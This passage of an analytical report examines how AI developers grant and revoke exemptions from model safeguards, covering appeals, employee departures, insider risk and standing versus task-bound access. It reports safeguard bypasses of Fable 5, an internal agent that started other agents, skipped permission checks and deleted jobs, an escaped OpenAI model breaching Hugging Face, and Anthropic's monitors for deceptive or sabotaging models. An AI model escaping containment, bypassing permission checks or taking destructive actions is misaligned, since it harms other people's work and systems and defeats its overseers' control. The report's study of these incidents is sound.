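Another method is to act only when two signals flag the same person. If the signals were independent and each had the error rates above, both would flag about 8 misusers and 1 honest person, so almost nine in ten of those flagged by both would be misusers. But real signals are rarely independent. A researcher who studies unusual exploits would probably trigger both a content classifier and a system that looks for unusual behaviour, for the same innocent reason.

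The period covered by the 1% also matters. If monitoring wrongly flags a fresh 1% of honest holders every month, about 11%, or more than 1,100 people, will be falsely flagged at least once within a year. Suspensions, even short ones, would then be common, and some holders would start to avoid legitimate work that might trigger one.

### Appeals and new applications

Anthropic publishes figures on appeals for its users as a whole. From January to June 2026, it banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. About 11% of appeals succeeded, reversing about 0.4% of the bans.

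Neither figure measures how often Anthropic bans accounts by mistake. Many of the banned accounts were probably fakes whose owners had no reason to appeal, and some honest people don't appeal either. Some appeals may concern bans from before January. But 42,000 reversals in six months show that wrongful bans happen regularly. Anthropic doesn't give separate figures for its access programmes, where fewer accounts are fake and a mistaken ban interrupts professional work.

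In an appeal, the developer reconsiders whether its decision was right, while in a new application it considers whether the person qualifies now. The engineer who had a good reason for her midnight requests needs an appeal, because her qualifications have not changed. If she can only reapply, she may send the same documents and get the same result without learning what caused the flag.

Anthropic lets refused applicants for its cyber programme reapply after seven days, and recommends doing so if something has changed or they have stronger evidence. It doesn't say whether people whose access it has withdrawn can also reapply. Someone whose whole account is banned can use the general appeal, but Anthropic has published no way to appeal the loss of the exemption alone.

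OpenAI publishes more about individual users, but little of it helps with a disputed decision. Its troubleshooting guide tells people who have lost Daybreak access to follow the instructions in their notice. Support cannot override a verification decision or give details of the checks behind it. These limits make the checks harder to defeat and prevent users from talking support staff into exceptions, but they also leave honest applicants guessing what went wrong.

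Organisations have an OpenAI account team they can ask, while independent researchers have only a web form. Individuals also have the fewest alternatives, because they cannot apply for Daybreak Red or move to a colleague's approved project.

### Losing access without misuse

Many removals have nothing to do with how the holder used the model. Holders can lose access because of the seat cap on Anthropic's higher tiers or because they leave their employer. OpenAI's security rules for individual Daybreak users have also led to removals.

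#### Hardware keys

OpenAI has given two dates for its hardware-key rule. On 10 August 2026, it announced that it would require the keys for "all individual accounts in Daybreak" from 1 September, but its troubleshooting guide gives existing users until 1 October to meet the requirements or lose access. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. The September date may have applied only to new applicants, or OpenAI may have extended the deadline after the announcement. In either case, an existing user who had no key on 15 September still had two weeks to get one.

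A user can now lose approval by turning off Advanced Account Security or by having no qualifying key registered. Fixing either problem does not restore access by itself. The user also has to verify their identity again and wait for a review that may end in refusal. The user keeps their ChatGPT account and its ordinary features.

There is a good reason for this, because a thief who had taken over the account might switch off the same setting, but it seems harsh for somebody who did so for ten minutes while changing phones. A fresh identity check establishes that the right person is back in control. If that check succeeds and nothing else has changed, it is less obvious why the application needs another review.

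Losing a key is less serious than removing the protection. The user can sign in with another registered key, or start recovery with a saved recovery key and wait 48 hours. Starting recovery does not by itself end Daybreak access. A user who loses every sign-in method and every recovery key may lose the account permanently, and Support cannot bypass the protection. A second hardware key is therefore a cheap precaution for anyone who depends on the access for work.

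The rule can also exclude people who try to comply. OpenAI does not accept the TrustKey T110 or T120 security keys for individual Daybreak access. People whose employer manages their account cannot turn on Advanced Account Security. OpenAI tells them to get access through their organisation, which may not help if the employer has never applied.

#### OpenAI's verification error

OpenAI also removed access from some individual Daybreak Blue users when it corrected its own mistake, a technical problem in its verification process. It apologised by email and asked the users to apply again.

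OpenAI has not said what the problem was or how many people it affected. The process may have approved people without completing a check. If so, OpenAI was right to check them again, even though the error was its own. It is harder to defend removing users' access first and then making them reapply under the current requirements, with no guarantee of approval. Someone who had joined before the hardware-key rule might have to buy a key to regain access lost through OpenAI's error.

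Unless it had a particular reason to distrust these accounts, OpenAI could have left access on for two weeks while people verified again, then revoked it only for those who failed or did not reply. It used a similar grace period for hardware keys. OpenAI doesn't report how long the affected users were without access or what work they had to postpone.

#### The order of June 2026

A US government order caused the largest documented loss of access. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the order barred foreign nationals inside and outside the country from using either model. Turner reports in *Anthropic Expands Life Sciences Push With Claude Science* that the order took effect immediately, so Anthropic suspended both models for everyone.

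The order came after researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic responded that other available models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities.

Many security experts objected. In Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026), Alex Stamos, of Stanford University and chief product officer at the AI security company Corridor, said he had reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and found no risk beyond those that other public models, including Chinese ones, already pose. Stamos works in the industry that lost access to the tool, but his argument is consistent with Anthropic's comparison.

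Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved them on 26 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after withdrawing it. On that date, Anthropic was still negotiating with officials over access to Mythos 5 for other members of Project Glasswing, in the United States and abroad. Foreign partners that Anthropic had already vetted therefore waited longer for Mythos 5 than the public did for Fable 5.

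Fable 5 was also more restricted when it returned. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time and passes those requests to Opus 4.8. Security researchers whose legitimate questions resembled the technique would have received answers from the weaker model.

There is little evidence of how much the 19 days harmed users. Neither report measures delayed projects or unpatched flaws. People could still use Anthropic's older models, and the new ones had been available for only three days, so few teams can have depended on them. The same order today would do far more damage, because security teams have since come to depend on Mythos models.

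The order did not concern anything users had done, so good conduct could not have saved their access. Users could not appeal to Anthropic either, because it had no power to make an exception. The practical defence is to keep a second supplier or an older model ready. For a hospital, this may mean applying to both OpenAI and Anthropic, and going through two sets of checks, so that it still has a working model if one is withdrawn.

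### Answers the holder already has

Even a fast and accurate revocation system cannot take back answers the model has already given. The grant application on orthopoxviruses took about an hour to write, so a reviewer who finished within two days would have been too late to affect it.

In another of Anthropic's cases, a group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic banned the group's accounts, but the group kept everything Claude had already produced for it. By then its members had built a set of simulation tools that worked offline and without Claude.

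How much this matters depends partly on the field. If a thief obtains an exploit through the hospital's account, the hospital can patch its servers so that the exploit no longer works on them. Other organisations with the same flaw remain exposed until they patch too, so it helps if the developer can tell the software's maker what the thief received. No comparable fix exists for knowledge about how to make a biological virus more dangerous.

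Besides helping with detection, stored conversations let the developer work out after revocation which answers the holder received and whom to warn. With zero data retention, that record may exist only on the customer's systems, or nowhere.

People who lose access usually keep a copy of the model's answers as well. When OpenAI removes someone's Daybreak access, it does not delete their existing chats, so they can still sign in and read the old answers.

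## Employees: who holds access and what happens when they leave

An exemption can also end because its holder changes jobs. If the hospital engineer resigns, the hospital keeps its grant, but someone there has to end her access. Anthropic and OpenAI face the same problem with their own employees, who often use new models before any customer can, sometimes with fewer safeguards.

### Developers' own staff

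Developers run some tests without the usual blocks so that they measure the model's abilities rather than the safeguards. In the cyber evaluations that Anthropic investigated in July 2026, the models ran without the classifiers and monitoring that normally guard against misuse, but still had their safety training. For some other tests, Anthropic uses "helpful-only" versions, which lack that training too.

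Staff also work with models that the company hasn't released. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it. They cite California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as relevant to internal use. Both state laws put duties on the developer as a company, which still decides which of its employees get access.

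Anthropic reviews a model before its staff start using it widely, and its *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers this review and the monitoring that follows. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes the review as short and mostly consisting of discussions among key people at the company. Anthropic began with a limited deployment of Model 2, which it keeps for internal use, in places with better controls.

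Anthropic uses automated monitors to check most internal users' activity on its models, and researchers read about 50 of the most worrying records a week. The monitors look mainly for a model that deceives its user, sabotages a task or weakens security. They might not flag an employee who asks for an exploit and gets one, because the model has done what its user wanted. Anthropic also plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and search them for worrying behaviour by people as well as models, but it has not finished that work.

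Anthropic's monitoring of its employees' AI use has gaps. An employee whose use it wasn't monitoring gave an agent an open-ended task, and the agent started other agents on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions let the new agents skip permission checks. Anthropic noticed only after other people's computing jobs disappeared, apparently because an agent had deleted them by accident. thezvi quotes the company as saying that its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of such clusters.

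Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes two later changes. The company is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections, and it has cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold customer data or model weights (the files that make up a trained model). The cut in standing access is a good precedent for exemptions, although it concerns stored files rather than permission to ask a model sensitive questions.

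The clearest example from OpenAI began when it gave some staff limited, monitored use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. After seeing unwanted behaviour that its earlier tests had missed, OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and strengthened the safeguards. It then restored access under continued monitoring. Everyone lost access because of what the model did, so the incident is little evidence of how OpenAI would treat one employee who no longer needed access.

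These measures control when a model enters the company and what its agents do there. None of them sets an end date for an employee's access or requires a new check when the employee changes teams. But some outside testing has a natural end. In one of Anthropic's biology tests, specialists from the consulting firm Deloitte worked with standard and helpful-only models over three days.

#### An internal setting that reached 50,000 contractors

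Anthropic's largest known lapse in internal access involved contractors. The company pays outside firms to supply people who help train its models by talking to them and rating their answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on any of these conversations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges.

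The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which turned off the blocking and also the logging that would have alerted reviewers to the traffic. The outside firms, not Anthropic, had vetted the contractors. Anthropic acknowledged that many of those firms could not have screened out even the less capable attackers it worries about, and it thinks such an attacker could probably have been hired.

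When Anthropic discovered the gap, it had a model search everything the contractors and its own teams had typed on these platforms during the period. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the other 440 came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 from the safety testing. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations were potentially dual-use. This is fairly reassuring about what happened, but it depends on the model having flagged the right conversations. Anthropic concluded that other gaps of this kind were now more likely.

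In November 2025, halfway through the lapse, Anthropic tightened its rules for large customers so that individual employees would need a reason for their exemptions. Its February 2026 risk report described exemptions for one life sciences company, for government users with security clearances and for a few hundred other people. The report left out the contractors, who numbered five times the life sciences company's maximum allowance. Anthropic has since raised its assessment of what the biological risk had been in February from "very low" to "low".

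A few contractors also exploited a flaw to get an API key, which they used for work nobody had assigned them. This access remained available for several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview without the biology classifiers. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. An expiry date on the key might have ended the access before the tip.

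Both incidents suggest that an exemption for all "internal" users is too broad. An employee testing a new classifier and a contractor rating answers about cooking may use the same system, but only the employee needs the biology block turned off. Anthropic already requires its large customers to make that distinction.

### Naming the people who need access

Until November 2025, if a large organisation got an exemption from Anthropic's biology and chemistry classifiers, the exemption covered everyone there. Anthropic still reviews the organisation's security but now limits access to employees who "demonstrably require it". The life sciences company can use up to 10,000 exemptions, so the group with access may still be large. Each exemption is assigned to an individual, so the company can check whether an employee who resigns holds one.

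Anthropic relies on the US government to vet users of Claude Gov, its product for classified government networks, both initially and on a continuing basis. Anthropic will serve any number of people there without the classifiers, provided they hold the right clearance and can reach the network. An official who loses her clearance should therefore also lose access to the model, even if Anthropic doesn't know about the change.

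In the cyber programme, Anthropic asks an in-house red team to give its name, its leader and its approximate headcount. Only members of that team can hold seats in the two higher tiers. For those tiers, the employer must also attest that it carries out background checks, uses accounts on its own email domain and controls the devices its staff work on. The account and device requirements also help when someone leaves, because the employer can close a company account and take back a company laptop.

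The named-team rule covers adding people, and Anthropic's public instructions set no deadline for removing someone who moves to another team. Still, it would make little sense to let her keep access she could no longer apply for. If a hospital uses outside penetration testers, their firm should apply for the higher tier. The hospital then doesn't have to track who works at the firm, but it still has to close any accounts it gave the testers on its own systems.

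An organisation's eligibility sometimes depends on particular people. A small testing firm without an industry accreditation or similar proof can qualify for Red Team Access if, among other things, at least two of its testers hold offensive security certificates. If exactly two do and one leaves, the firm no longer meets a condition of its approval. The same could happen to an in-house team that qualified through one member's conference talks. Anthropic could reasonably ask for a replacement within a month or two instead of ending everyone else's access.

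OpenAI's cyber contract has a simpler test. A customer may give access only to personnel "with a valid need". An engineer who moves from security testing to hospital procurement fails that test on her first day in the new job, even though her employer and login haven't changed. OpenAI leaves the customer to judge who has a valid need and to withdraw access when that need ends. The contract also bars the customer from sharing "Approved Access Credentials" with third parties, which presumably include former employees. These credentials are the organisation's ID, its API keys and the IDs of specific approved users.

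OpenAI's biology form covers employees in more detail. Applicants tick the statements that apply to them, including one about insider risk. An organisation that ticks it promises periodic access reviews and a named overseer, who must also watch for insider threats. It also promises background checks where appropriate, separation of duties for people with powerful accounts, and channels for reporting misconduct, such as an anonymous whistleblower line.

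Separation of duties means that one person cannot complete a sensitive step alone. For example, the scientist who wants access would not be the administrator who grants it. The named overseer is probably the most useful of these controls, because an access review is easy to postpone when nobody is responsible for it. The overseer can leave too, so a laboratory should name a successor before that happens and tell OpenAI.

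### Following one departure

A grant to an organisation continues when an employee leaves because the developer attaches it to an account number. If the hospital engineer leaves, her colleagues can continue without a new application, but neither developer can be expected to know she has gone. The hospital's personnel department knows first, its IT department closes her main account, and an administrator of the AI product has to remove her access to it.

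Suppose an employee leaves. She has a seat in the approved workspace, an open browser session, a nightly script that uses a key she created, and an agent halfway through a long job. She also knows the password to her team's shared test account.

| Step | Who usually does it | What she could still use if nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Close her identity account | IT department | Every product she signs in to through the hospital |
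| End her sessions | IT department or product administrator | A browser that is already signed in |
| Remove her from workspaces and roles | Product administrator | The grant itself, if she has any other way to sign in |
| Replace keys | Administrator and the script's new owner | Any key she copied, from any computer |
| Stop or reassign agents | Her team leader | Work that continues without supervision |
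| Change shared passwords | Whoever manages the account | An account that looks like a colleague's |

Closing a departing employee's identity account is most effective at organisations that use single sign-on. OpenAI requires single sign-on for Daybreak Red, and Anthropic requires it for Specialized Access but doesn't list it as a requirement for Defense Access or Red Team Access. If an employer hasn't set it up, the employee may have a separate login that still works after IT has closed all her other accounts.

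Even with single sign-on, closing a departing employee's account may prevent only new logins. Claude Enterprise sessions can last up to 28 days if the administrator has set that limit, so a session she began on her last morning could continue for four weeks after she leaves. This is a good reason to also remove her from the workspace, which should make the old session harmless because she can no longer use the grant through it.

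She may also belong to more of the hospital's accounts than her manager remembers, such as both its Claude account and its Console account. On OpenAI's API, some customers manage members by hand and others use groups that synchronise with a staff directory. If the hospital deletes her by hand but leaves her in the directory group, the next synchronisation could add her back.

API keys are the easiest thing to miss when an employee leaves, because they may not depend on her login. According to Anthropic's guide to its administrative API in 2025, keys stayed active after a user was removed because they belonged to the organisation. At that time, an OpenAI key tied to a person stopped working when she left the project, but a key for a service account didn't. A departing employee can take a working key with her, and the nightly scan of the hospital's servers can fail if it relies on a key that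 stops working. The administrator should give the scanning script a new credential and check that it works before cancelling the old one.

Keys under Defense Access last at most seven days, which makes a mistake less serious, and temporary tokens leave an employee no lasting secret to copy. The hospital would still have to make sure that she can't change the script or the server it runs on.

An agent is harder to hand over than a script, since it may be making decisions that only the departing employee understood. If it runs on the project's key, closing her account doesn't stop it. It might keep testing a server after the agreed period has ended, or send its results to a folder that only she reads. In the incident on Anthropic's cluster, one agent had started others, so the team leader should look for everything her agent started and stop any job that nobody is willing to take over.

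A former employee who knows a shared password may still be able to sign in after leaving. If she uses her old team's test account a month later, the records will attribute her activity to the team, and a misuse investigation could begin with the wrong person. OpenAI tells users of its Rosalind biology models not to share credentials. A team that already shares a password can fix this by changing it on the day anyone leaves and then giving each person a separate account.

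#### Moving to another team

A transfer within the hospital is easier to overlook. Her identity account stays open because she still needs email, and her sessions and keys continue to work. Taking her out of the security group removes any access that came from membership, but a role that an administrator gave her directly stays until somebody remembers to remove it.

Managers also have a reason to delay. The new person in her old job may need her help for a few weeks, which is easier to give if she can still open the workspace. The hospital could let her keep access for a fixed handover period of two weeks, put the end date in the administrator's calendar and require her manager to ask again if she needs longer.

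#### When the administrator or applicant leaves

Anthropic says that only an owner or administrator can manage a grant in the Console. If the hospital's only administrator resigns, nobody may be left who can remove her or add her replacement. A second administrator avoids this but counts toward the seat cap in the higher tiers, which matters little for a team of 12 with 25 seats.

The person who signed the application promised to tell OpenAI if its answers became outdated. After that person leaves, the hospital will struggle to keep that promise if the only copy of the answers is in a closed mailbox. Anthropic lets customers download the application and terms as a PDF, and the hospital should keep a copy where the next administrator will find it. A firm that serves clients should also update Anthropic when its security contact leaves, or the company officer who signs off on each service,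 since Anthropic asks for both names.

#### Individual approvals

Individual approval, by contrast, belongs to one person's account. If the hospital engineer has this approval, she keeps it when she resigns, and the hospital cannot remove it.

This suits an independent researcher whose work continues from one job to the next. But the approval does not give her permission to test anyone's servers. While she works at the hospital, it can authorise her to test its systems. After she leaves, she has no right to test them, but she could still send the model the same request, and the developer would see no change in her account.

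Employers should not let staff use individual approvals for company work just because the organisation's application is slow. This is also risky for the employee, because Anthropic does not let people change the email address on an account. An engineer who applied as an individual with her hospital email address could have trouble signing in once the hospital closes her mailbox, and might have to apply again from a new account.

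University laboratories fall between the two arrangements. Under OpenAI's academic plan for Rosalind, the lead researcher controls access. That person probably knows when a doctoral student has finished, but a central IT department may not, especially if the student keeps a university account. However, students often continue to help with a paper after they graduate, and a busy professor may see no reason to remove their access.

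### What former employees have done with leftover access

Studies of ordinary computer crime suggest that the weeks around an employee's departure deserve extra attention. *Insider Threat Control* (2011), by Michael Hanley and Joji Montelibano of Carnegie Mellon University, drew on more than 600 insider crimes. Many of the people who stole intellectual property took at least some of it within 30 days of leaving.

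Sabotage often comes later, after the person has left. The *Insider Threat Study* (2005), by Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues at the US Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon, examined 49 cases of computer sabotage in critical infrastructure. Former employees or contractors committed 59% of them. Both studies covered only discovered crimes, so an employer cannot use them to estimate how likely a given leaver is to do harm. Most people who resign presumably take nothing and never try their old password.

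Two court cases show the damage former employees can do when they still have access. Sudhish Ramesh, an engineer, resigned from Cisco, the network equipment company, in about April 2018. According to the US Justice Department's account of his guilty plea, he got into Cisco's cloud systems on 24 September 2018 and ran code that deleted 456 virtual machines. More than 16,000 accounts on Cisco's WebEx Teams service went down for up to two weeks. Cisco spent about $1.4 million in staff time on repairs and refunded over $1 million to customers. A court sentenced Ramesh to two years in prison.

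The second case involves a login more like a shared AI credential. A man left NCS, a Singapore technology company, on 16 November 2022 but could still use an administrator login for its software-testing system. He logged in repeatedly from 6 January 2023, according to court documents reported by the broadcaster CNA in June 2024. On 18 and 19 March he ran a script that deleted 180 virtual servers one at a time, costing NCS S$917,832. He received a prison sentence of two years and eight months.

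In both cases, at least four months passed between the departure and the damage. A quarterly review comparing active accounts with the list of current staff would have taken place in that time, and could have prevented the deletions if it had covered the right credentials. An annual review could have come after the deletions. Even a quarterly review might not have caught the first logins at NCS, which came seven weeks after the man left.

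#### How far this applies to AI

The Cisco engineer could delete machines because he had reached the systems that ran them. A former hospital employee with a leftover AI exemption has no such control over the hospital's servers, unless an agent on the same account can reach them. But the less restricted model gives the former employee better help with attacking anyone, including targets with no connection to the hospital.

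Employers have less incentive to remove former employees' AI access because the harm from its misuse may fall on a stranger, whereas Cisco and NCS paid for the damage themselves. OpenAI's cyber contract restores some of that incentive by making the customer liable. A large hospital would take this liability seriously, provided its lawyers had told the IT department about it.

Anthropic thinks it unlikely, "though not implausible", that an attacker would exploit a trusted user's exemption to make a biological or chemical weapon. It pays outside firms to look for leaked keys on the dark web, particularly keys from organisations with exemptions. These searches could reveal a former employee who tries to sell a key, but not one who uses it privately. Anthropic's monitoring of trusted customers' use is more likely to detect private use, although a skilled tester who continues the same kind of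 work after leaving would show much the same pattern of use as before.

The finding about theft before departure probably applies more directly. An engineer who plans to leave can ask the model for exploits while she is still authorised to use it, and she can keep the answers. Closing her account on her last day would not prevent this. The hospital could move her to the ordinary model with standard safeguards when she gives notice, but it would then lose much of her help during the handover. This seems excessive for a two-person security team unless there is another warning sign, but it may be worth the inconvenience for an organisation doing the most sensitive biology.

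Larger groups also tend to leave more exemptions behind. If 10% of the holders at the life sciences company with 10,000 exemptions left each year, and the company missed 1% of the removals, it would have 1,000 departures and 10 leftover exemptions a year. If each review found all of them, a leftover exemption would last half the review interval on average.

| Time between reviews | Leftover exemptions at any one time, on average |
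|---|---|
| 12 months | 5 |
| 3 months | 1.25 |
| 1 week | 0.1 |

A team with 25 seats would lose two or three people a year and, at the same error rate, would have one leftover exemption every 40 years. Small teams may well make more mistakes because they tend to handle departures by hand, but even at a 10% error rate, the team would leave an exemption behind only every four years.

The large company could run the weekly comparison automatically by matching its list of exempt users against its staff directory. This takes little effort and doesn't bother the researchers who remain. It would miss a copied key or a shared password, which wouldn't appear on a list of people. It would also miss someone who still works there but has moved to a job that no longer needs the model.

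## Standing and task-bound grants compared

A task-bound grant ends with its task, so it can't stay open after its holder leaves the job, but the holder has to make a new request before each piece of work. For the hospital engineer, approval could take ten minutes on a quiet day or two days during an attack. Much of the choice between standing and task-bound grants therefore depends on how quickly someone can approve a request.

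### The case for standing grants

Defenders don't choose when an attack starts. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) identifies the attacker as an unreleased OpenAI model that had escaped from a test.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the security team had a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions and wanted a model to help reconstruct them. The team first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, on its own computers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

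Bianco, who works for the security group Cisco Talos, writes that changing models delayed the response. Hugging Face mentions no delay, so it is uncertain whether the blocks caused one. It also doesn't say whether it held an exemption, so the incident doesn't show how well one would have worked. But the incident is a good reason to arrange access beforehand, because the attack lasted about a weekend and Anthropic aims to decide applications for Defense Access, its lowest cyber tier, within two days.

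Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says open models let his team work "without asking anyone's permission" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). His business depends on open models, but a defender with no stake in them would have the same problem if each incident needed a new approval.

Researchers also benefit from standing access because they often can't describe a task until they are well into it. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to study V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and found that it sometimes skipped a safety check. An attacker could use this flaw to read and overwrite memory, but only inside a protected area called a sandbox. The model also found a second flaw, which is generally needed to get out of the sandbox.

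A researcher with a grant for the first flaw would have had to stop and ask whether the escape counted as the same task. A grant to "study V8" would avoid the question, but it could stay open for months and cover almost anything a browser researcher does, which would make it hardly different from a standing grant.

Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security firm SpecterOps, told OpenAI that fewer unnecessary refusals help researchers "preserve momentum". He said GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to solve problems that earlier models had failed to solve in weeks of on-and-off attempts. OpenAI published this in its launch announcement, and some of the gain must come from the model being more capable. But a researcher who loses a day between two steps of an argument may have to work out the first step again.

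### The case for task-bound grants

A standing grant stays active on nights, weekends and holidays, when its holder usually isn't using it. *The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025), a paper on access to data in the cloud, defines standing permissions as broad, long-lived rights that often remain active long after the original task ends. Failures to manage identities and access were the most frequent threat in cloud breaches, according to an analysis of prominent incidents that the paper cites.

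CrowdStrike, a security company, reports that attackers abused valid accounts in 35% of cloud incidents in 2025. It also warns that people accumulate access as their responsibilities change because nobody removes their old permissions. CrowdStrike has a commercial interest in the problem, and its figure doesn't show how many of those attackers would have failed if access had been temporary.

*CreepScope* (2026), a paper on AI agents that use software tools, defines unnecessary access more exactly, as everything an agent can do now beyond the minimum it needs for the current step. Some of that excess may be useful at a later step. The rest has no further use in the workflow, so removing it doesn't hinder the work.

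The same distinction applies to people. The hospital engineer doesn't need her exemption while she is at lunch, but she will need it again in the afternoon. Once she has installed the patch, she no longer needs it. A task-bound grant removes this leftover access without anyone having to notice it.

It also gives investigators something to compare her behaviour with. Suppose she requests access to validate one flaw in the hospital's web server between Monday and Wednesday. If someone then uses her account to request exploits against a bank's software, a reviewer can see the mismatch at once. Under a standing grant for "defensive security work", the reviewer would have much less to compare that request with.

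A stated purpose is easy to invent, however. Aaj TV's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* reports that attackers in recent breaches tricked models into treating the attacks as legitimate defensive work. Such attackers could presumably lie on a form too. The form is most useful when somebody can check it against another record, such as a work ticket or the server owner's written permission.

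### Where current programmes fall

Anthropic and OpenAI both rely mainly on standing approval, but they make customers decide or apply again at different points.

| Arrangement | What the developer approves once | What needs a further decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's cyber grant for internal work | An organisation or individual and a tier | Nothing, while the work stays within the tier | Nobody |
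| OpenAI's Daybreak | A user or organisation and a tier | Turning on reduced safeguards for a request or session | The user or the customer's program |
| Anthropic's approval for work with clients | The organisation's internal access | Each service or product | Anthropic |
| Security tests by an in-house team with Anthropic's Red Team Access | The team | Each test | Someone with authority over the systems |

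OpenAI's request switch comes closest to a short activation, but the user doesn't have to give a reason or wait for anybody.

Anthropic separately approves each service a firm offers to customers, so each approval is narrower than a general licence to serve clients. It is still not tied to a task, because one service can cover hundreds of jobs over several years. Anthropic aims to decide these applications in about a week, and applicants cannot edit or withdraw them after submission. A firm that mostly repeats the same service can manage with that wait, but one that creates a new service for every client would struggle.

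The authorisation for each security test is task-bound, but it is given outside the AI system. If a hospital authorises a test for Monday and Tuesday, the tester's exemption is still in force on Wednesday. None of the four arrangements automatically ends the developer's grant when a job is finished.

### A model of exposure and friction

A simple model can show how much each type of grant leaves open and how much waiting it causes:

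Exposure = holders × hours open

Friction = requests × (form time + waiting time)

If 50 people have standing access for a year, they have 438,000 person-hours of access (50 × 8,760). If each person instead gets an eight-hour grant for each of 20 tasks a year, the total is 8,000 person-hours (50 × 20 × 8), about 98% lower, but the task-bound grants require 1,000 requests.

All these numbers are illustrative. The next table adds two less drastic options, assuming 230 working days a year.

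| When access is open | Open person-hours a year | Reduction | Requests a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 438,000 | None | 0 |
| Eight hours every working day | 92,000 | 79% | 0 |
| 24 hours for each task | 24,000 | 95% | 1,000 |
| Eight hours for each task | 8,000 | 98% | 1,000 |

Closing access outside working hours removes 79% of the exposure without requiring anyone to request access, but it would also lock out an engineer responding to an attack at midnight. Extending each grant from eight hours to 24 triples the exposure but still leaves it 95% below the figure for year-round access, and people don't have to make a second request when a task runs late.

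The friction depends almost entirely on the wait. Suppose each form takes ten minutes to fill in.

| Wait for each request | Waiting a year, all 50 people | Waiting a year, each person | Waiting and forms, all 50 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes | 167 hours | 3 hours 20 minutes | 333 hours |
| Four hours | 4,000 hours | 80 hours | 4,167 hours |
| Two days | 48,000 hours | 40 days | 48,167 hours |

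With a ten-minute wait, the company removes about 1,300 person-hours of open access for each hour of friction. That falls to about 100 with a four-hour wait and about nine with a two-day wait. A two-day wait is also six times as long as the access itself lasts.

The engineer doesn't necessarily lose an hour of work by waiting an hour, since they can do something else in the meantime. But if an intruder is inside the hospital's network, the delay can do much more harm than an hour of lost work. An open hour does harm only if somebody misuses it. The model is enough to compare two arrangements for the same team, but deciding how much waiting to accept also requires estimates of the harm from delay and from misuse.

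It also treats every open hour alike. If a typical task takes three hours, five hours of each eight-hour window are unnecessary. Letting people close the window when they finish would cut the 8,000 hours to 3,000 without adding requests.

### How the model holds up against different threats

The 98% reduction is a fair estimate of the protection against a thief who tries a stolen login only once. If the company's tasks are spread evenly across all hours of the year, the thief has about a 1.8% chance of trying the login while its owner has access.

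A patient thief does much better. Suppose the 20 tasks fall at random times, each opening an eight-hour window, and the thief can use the login for *L* hours. Windows open at an average rate of λ = 20/8,760 per hour. The chance that the thief finds at least one open is then:

1 − e^(−λ(*L* + 8))

The extra eight hours account for windows that opened before the theft. The chance is about 33% for a login that works for a week and 81% for one that works for a month. Short windows therefore need short-lived credentials. A company that adopts task-bound grants but leaves passwords and sessions valid for months gets much less protection than it would expect from the exposure figure.

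Task-bound grants help more reliably when people leave. A forgotten eight-hour grant ends the same day, while a forgotten standing grant lasts until somebody finds it. This assumes that the former employee can't get a new grant, but she can if her account still works and nobody reads the requests.

Whether task-bound grants protect against changes in purpose depends on whether people have to think about the request form. A security team that gradually takes on work for outside clients would have to describe that work in each request, giving the company and the developer repeated chances to object. But if the software fills in last month's answers, most people will leave them unchanged.

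Task-bound grants protect least against a dishonest holder who waits for an approved window. An employee with 20 windows a year can collect many exploits in each one, so she can do almost as much harm as she could with a standing grant, even though her exposure is 98% lower. Monitoring her requests is more useful here, especially if the reviewer can compare them with the task she described.

#### A switch in the wrong hands

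A switch that the holder controls has a similar weakness, because a thief who has taken over the engineer's account can turn it on with one extra click.

The company could make the switch harder to misuse by requiring the engineer to touch a physical security key each time she activates access. This would stop a thief who has copied her browser session but doesn't have the key. It wouldn't stop malicious software on her own computer that waits until she has activated access and then sends its own requests. Requiring a colleague's approval would add another check, but a colleague may not be available at midnight.

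#### Approval by habit

If the company receives 1,000 requests a year and its reviewer works 250 days, the reviewer has to decide on about four requests a day. If one request in 1,000 is illegitimate, the reviewer will see about one a year. After several months without a reason to refuse, the reviewer could easily start approving familiar names without reading the forms.

Reviewing requests would be harder for the developer. If 200 organisations of this size sent it every request, it would receive 200,000 a year, or 800 each working day. At ten minutes each, the reviews would occupy about 17 full-time staff. The developer would have a strong incentive to shorten the reviews, and its staff would know less about each task than the holder's manager does.

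Even if the reviewer approves every request automatically, each grant still ends at its time limit. The company would keep most of the reduction in leftover access but lose the human judgement that justified the wait. It may be better to drop human approval for routine requests and have someone read the unusual ones. If 950 of the 1,000 requests were routine, the reviewer would read about one a week and could examine it properly.

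### What researchers have experienced

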